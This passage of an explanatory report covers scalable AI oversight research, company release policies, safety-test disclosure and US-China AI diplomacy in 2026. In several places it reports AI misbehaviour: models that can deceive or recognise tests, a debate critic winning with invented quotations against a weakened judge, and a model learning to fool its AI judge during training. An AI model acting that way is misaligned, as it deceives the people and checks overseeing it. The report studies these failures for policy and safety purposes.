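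On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers the same dangers as Concordia's assessment. As Liu reports, the company defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably guide, change or shut down a model. In each area of risk, the policy sorts new models into three levels:

- L1 models are less capable than the strongest model whose weights anyone can download.
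- L2 models match or exceed the strongest open model but not the best models that companies keep behind their own services.
- L3 models match or exceed those closed models.

DeepSeek can release the weights of a model at L2 or above only if an ethics committee of at least seven members approves. An L3 release also requires an assessment that leaves a documented margin of safety. Before releasing any model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the safeguards used in its own service, because users who download the weights do not get them.

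The tests cover what a model can do, what it is inclined to do and whether safeguards work, according to *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), an article by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. A model's inclinations are harder to measure when it recognizes a test, as Concordia's results show. Neither news account mentions debate, weak-to-strong training or AI critique. As they describe it, the policy governs whether to release a finished model, and a company could follow it whatever training method it uses.

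ByteDance provides the least evidence of using these methods on its own models. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a top-level unit that grew out of a data team from 2023 and is led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. Its work includes finding and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, setting standards and evaluating quality for ByteDance's models. Models could help with some of this by criticizing or rating text, but TechNode does not report that they do, and none of the listed work resembles debate or weak-to-strong training. The new department is separate from Seed, which co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper by Feng and colleagues.

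### What published safety tests can show

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, 31 models had a published safety result for that specific model. Only nine, or 1.1%, had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The other 13 presumably had some safety information but no result for the specific model.

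The percentage depends on what counts as a release. Suppose a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest. If each size counts as a release, the disclosure rate is 12.5%, even though the company tested its most capable version. The count also goes back to 2021, when language models were much weaker, so the average could hide recent improvement in disclosure. Concordia published its DeepSeek assessment in late November, after the count had ended. If SemiAnalysis repeated the count, the assessment could add a release to the 31 with a published result, but not to the nine that had one by launch, because the model was already available.

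The lack of a company report does not mean that nobody tested a model. SemiAnalysis notes that companies could have run tests privately. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymized most of the results it reported. One exception was its tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, nine of which it rated medium risk.

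Test results also don't always concern the dangers that oversight research addresses. A CAICT report covered in another issue of *AI Safety in China* found that Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods but tend to cover different topics. Foreign tests emphasize the risks of the most advanced models and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values. A company could therefore publish a result for every model without disclosing anything about deception or loss of control.

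A fair comparison with Western companies would need a count made by the same rules, including small models and releases from 2021 onward. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The index describes companies' policies and practices, while SemiAnalysis counts test results for individual releases, so comparing them cannot show how far China lags behind the West in disclosure.

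Accounts of training are better evidence of whether companies use oversight methods than even a reliable comparison, which would provide little. A company could train with debate and publish no test results, or publish thorough results for a model trained entirely on human ratings. To show that it uses scalable oversight, a company would have to state who or what judged the model's answers, how capable that judge was compared with the model, and whether the judge already knew the correct answers. DeepMind gave all three details for its debate experiment, but only for a research model.

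## What shared research can do for coordination between countries

If Chinese and American researchers study the same oversight methods, their governments may find it easier to agree on how to handle advanced AI. This argument has five steps:

1. Researchers in both countries read the same papers.
2. They therefore see the same problem.
3. They therefore give their governments similar advice.
4. The governments follow the advice and reach an agreement.
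5. Each government can check that the other is keeping it.

If concern about the safety problem spread along with the methods, the first two steps of the argument hold and the remaining obstacles are mostly political. If only the methods spread, the argument fails at the second step, because an engineer who uses weak-to-strong training to reduce labeling learns nothing from it about losing control of AI and so has no warning to pass on.

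If Chinese researchers restated the problem in their own terms, the argument works only up to the third step. The researchers would all advise their governments to keep AI under control, but they would recommend different policies. An oversight researcher might ask for tests of whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger model's mistakes. A supporter of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 45° Law might ask for more money for safety, and a supporter of co-alignment might ask for research on AI with a conscience.

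The second failure is less serious than it looks, because a government needs only a few advisers. Even if nine out of ten Chinese papers on weak-to-strong training were about saving money, the researchers who wrote the rest could still brief a ministry.

But advisers who share a worry may understand it differently. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one emerging elsewhere. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds three prominent scientists broadly reasonable about the dangers but sometimes vague on the details. Its author suspects that they have not had to defend their views in the kind of hard argument common on forums like LessWrong. The essay also holds that ordinary people and political elites in different countries tend to share common sense about such things. If so,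 Chinese scientists could have come to the same worry without reading Western papers, and shared research would explain less than the argument assumes.

### Experts as advisers to governments

The best-known theory of how experts bring governments together comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, describes what he calls epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject that matters for policy. Their members share four things:

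- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for deciding whether a claim is true
- a common policy project, which they presumably pursue because they think it will benefit people.

In this theory, experts gain influence because governments often cannot predict the effects of their choices, and a government's success depends on what other governments do. Governments turn to experts to explain how the problem works and the likely effects of each option. If the experts also gain positions in ministries and international organizations, their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. A government they have persuaded may then influence others.

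One of Haas's examples is the threat to the ozone layer. Political experience was little help in deciding how to respond to a hypothesized danger to an invisible layer of gas seven to fifteen miles up.

Losing control of AI is a similar kind of problem, and the researchers who began scalable oversight fit most of the definition. They share a concern about advanced AI and a belief that the problem arises because training rewards convincing mistakes when raters cannot detect them. Chinese and Western researchers, taken as one group, fit the definition less well, partly because their experiments tend to measure success differently.

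Oversight researchers in both countries lack a common policy project. Ozone experts could tell governments which chemicals to phase out. An oversight researcher can tell a government that debate seems to help when the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors, but that finding doesn't suggest any particular law or treaty.

Haas also accepted that how far states follow expert networks still depends strongly on the international distribution of power. In the same issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War and found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. AI is at the center of the rivalry between the United States and China, so the theory gives reason to expect little from experts here.

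### Missile defense and nuclear tests

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that a community of American experts played a key role in creating an international understanding of arms control. Policymakers adopted some of the experts' ideas, which then spread to other countries.

One of these ideas was that both sides may be safer if neither builds missile defenses, because if one side builds them, the other has a reason to build more missiles to get through. American and Soviet scientists could discuss such questions at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in 1957. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses.

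Adler's account is encouraging for oversight research in two ways. The community it describes began in one country, so a field does not have to be international from the start. That community was also a collection of factions with enough in common to oppose their rivals, so researchers who disagree about co-alignment or the 45° Law might still work together to persuade governments that people must be able to supervise AI.

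One can also explain the treaty without the scientists. When the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected them. Two years later the US Senate approved an American defense system, which left the Soviet Union facing an expensive race against a richer rival. Soviet leaders could have changed their minds for that reason alone. Adler presents his account as an alternative to structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by their relative power. But both theories can explain the treaty, so we cannot use it to decide which is right.

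The research as a whole has a similar weakness. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticizes it for concentrating on groups of scientists and on single cases. A case in which experts spoke up and a treaty followed does not show how often experts speak up and no treaty follows. Haas's contributors tried to address this by comparing countries where expert communities were active with countries where they were not.

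Technical help is easier to trace than persuasion, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives two Cold War examples. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear testing, which helped arms control agreements progress.

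In both examples, technical experts gave governments a tool for something the governments already wanted to do. Oversight research could do the same, which may be a more realistic goal than persuasion because it doesn't require first changing what governments want.

### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues also examined which kinds of AI safety research rivals could work on today. They count two activities as cooperation. Coordination means that countries acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration means that they do the work together. They looked for four risks:

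- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could reveal secrets about other strategic technology, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these criteria to four areas of research.

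| Area | Example | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about hardware or security, or a partner could hide a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries could shape the rules to their own advantage | Less challenging |
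| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner could misuse it or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Tests could reveal secrets or ways to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification suitable for cooperation between rivals because it can often be limited to claims both sides already know about. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft fly over their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. They also judged protocols suitable, because protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. They consider the other two areas riskier but do not say that rivals should avoid them.

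They did not assess debate or weak-to-strong training, but they give RLHF as an example of a safety method that also improves performance. The two oversight methods probably do the same, so both carry some risk on the first criterion. Debate slightly raised a model's peak accuracy in Google DeepMind's experiment, and better performance was the original goal of several weak-to-strong papers.

Feng and colleagues' method improves a model's reasoning with much less computing power than direct training needs. This matters most to developers who are short of chips, and the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced ones. Feng and colleagues work in China and have already published the method, so the United States cannot withhold it, even if an American official might see it as research to keep from China.

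Published experiments on exam questions reveal few secrets, but a detailed description of a company's working oversight system could show an attacker what the system misses. Debate also raises a specific problem under the last criterion. When DeepMind's researchers weakened the judge, the critic often won with invented quotations, so sharing a method for training debaters could also help someone train a model to lie persuasively.

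By these criteria, the training methods belong with the two more challenging areas. Tests of whether oversight works are easier to share because they reveal the mistakes a judge misses without by themselves making any model more capable. Examples include Recchia and colleagues' collection of answers with marked errors, and the deception score from Renmin University and Tencent. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues argue that cooperating to evaluate the systems that monitor AI seems less risky than cooperating to evaluate the models.

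A common format for reporting oversight experiments, including basic facts about the judge, would be easier still. It would be a protocol in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, and would let each country interpret the other's results without exchanging models or training methods.

### The cases for openness and caution

The case for openness is that AI's risks cross borders. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) argue that only coalitions of companies or countries can address many of the risks AI poses to society. They say that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost".

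Sharing research would also reduce duplicated work. Later teams that used debate to label training data did not build on the Beijing Jiaotong study, though they could have learned about the problems with weak judges from its negative result.

Casper and Mindermann cite Bucknall and colleagues for the claim that research on managing AI's risks is often an area of mutual interest, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. But Bucknall and colleagues also warn that safety research can make a system more capable and more suitable for deployment, so a country that helps a rival solve an oversight problem may also help it release a powerful model sooner.

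American officials have a broader reason for caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters story that AsiaOne published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An official who agrees must weigh any benefit of shared research against the risk of shrinking that lead.

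The case for openness is stronger for debate and weak-to-strong training. The basic methods have been public for years, so secrecy would protect little, and the evidence about their failures is still limited and scattered. Caution makes more sense for unpublished training methods and for details of the systems companies rely on to monitor their own models.

### Agreement among scientists in Singapore

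Researchers from both countries already meet to discuss these questions. Singapore organized scientific exchanges on AI safety in April 2025 and May 2026, and each led to a statement of research priorities. The first statement covered risk assessment, methods for building safer systems, and control of systems after deployment. The second added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent harm had not been enough.

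More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 statement. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions: Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was a lead writer along with Casper and Mindermann. Other contributors came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All of them took part as individuals rather than for their employers.

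Zhou proposed the 45° Law and also had a role in the 2026 statement. This suggests that Chinese researchers can restate the problem and still agree with others on what to study. But a list of research topics is easier to agree on than a policy, because a list can include everyone's priorities.

In the 2026 statement, Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside their companies, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to understand and check the oversight itself. They call for ways to verify oversight that developers have delegated to AI. This adds to the original problem the question of whether people can supervise the AI that does the judging.

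The statement also shows that the links between scientists and governments are incomplete. Its contributors include two people from CAICT, a Chinese government-affiliated institute, and staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, but nobody who works for the US government. American researchers can still advise officials at home, but the statement did not bring American and Chinese officials together.

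The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence about what advanced AI can do and how to manage its risks, while the Singapore statement sets out what to study next. The British government led work on the report, which has a 2026 edition. The interim version in May 2024 involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN. Bucknall and colleagues consider such reviews a suitable form of cooperation, but warn that political pressure could distort them.

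The same people appear repeatedly in these projects. Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write early editions of the International AI Safety Report, co-wrote the cooperation paper with Bucknall, and worked on the 2026 Singapore statement. This fits Haas's picture of a community building lasting institutions. It also means the three documents are not independent signs of worldwide agreement, since a small group of well-connected researchers shaped all of them.

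The China AI Safety and Development Association could help bring oversight research to Chinese officials, though it cannot make them interested in it. Chinese institutions formed the association in 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expect it to shape discussion of advanced AI's risks in China and abroad, depending on how it handles domestic challenges and growing international tension.

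### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI mainly through economic officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes talks on AI during trade consultations in September. In New York, the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25.

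As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that it had produced no formal agreement on AI, only plans for a line to report incidents. In the official statements that followed, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next round due in November, and set up a channel for incidents. The quoted passages do not limit what developers may build or provide for inspections.

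The Chinese statement calls the talks an "AI Dialogue", while the American one calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. The American name does not mean that the governments are discussing systems far smarter than humans, though someone searching for government interest in superintelligence could easily read it that way.

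According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the American side expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The same article notes that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

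Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence, along with energy and farm products, as an area for more cooperation. The same day, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

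Bessent gave the most specific account of the meeting. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but not this military agreement, so it is unclear whether both governments would describe the commitment the same way.

### Whether oversight research made a difference

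The Singapore statement clearly drew on research about supervising AI, but the agreements between the two governments show no such influence. They concern incidents, model testing and human control, which officials could have thought of without experiments on debate or weak-to-strong generalization.

The two governments had also started talking well before the latest agreements. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promises of 2026 extend that idea to other military decisions. The worry that a machine might start a war is much older than research on scalable oversight, so the agreements would probably have happened without that research.

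Oversight researchers may have influenced governments indirectly. They belong to the wider community that warned governments about losing control of AI, and officials may have absorbed the worry without knowing where it came from. Haas's theory predicts this kind of influence, which leaves little trace in official statements. Xi's phrase about human control is weak evidence of it, because Chinese officials have long called for "controllable" AI. Better evidence would be briefing papers, or a change in a government's position soon after scientists had advised it.

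Oversight research could still help the two governments carry out their agreements. A government can technically keep a promise of human involvement by having an officer approve the plans an AI system recommends, but approval protects nobody if the officer cannot tell a good plan from a bad one. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked GPT-4's answers did slightly worse than if they had accepted every one. The study used exam-style questions, which are very different from military decisions, but it shows that adding a human reviewer does not always catch more mistakes. The two governments could compare ways of testing whether reviewers notice when an AI system is wrong, without revealing any military plans.

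The incident channel also needs a definition of an incident. Bucknall and colleagues say that a reporting standard should settle which types of incident to report, how serious they must be, and who receives what information. A cyberattack by an AI agent would be an obvious candidate, but it is less clear whether a company should report a model that learned to fool its AI judge during training, as happened in DeepMind's experiment. An oversight researcher could help officials decide whether such a failure is a routine research problem or a warning that another country needs to hear.

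Checking compliance would remain difficult. An outside inspector might be able to confirm how much computing power a company used, but could hardly confirm that an officer had carefully considered an AI system's advice. For now, the agreements on military decisions therefore depend on trust. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where, according to AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce.
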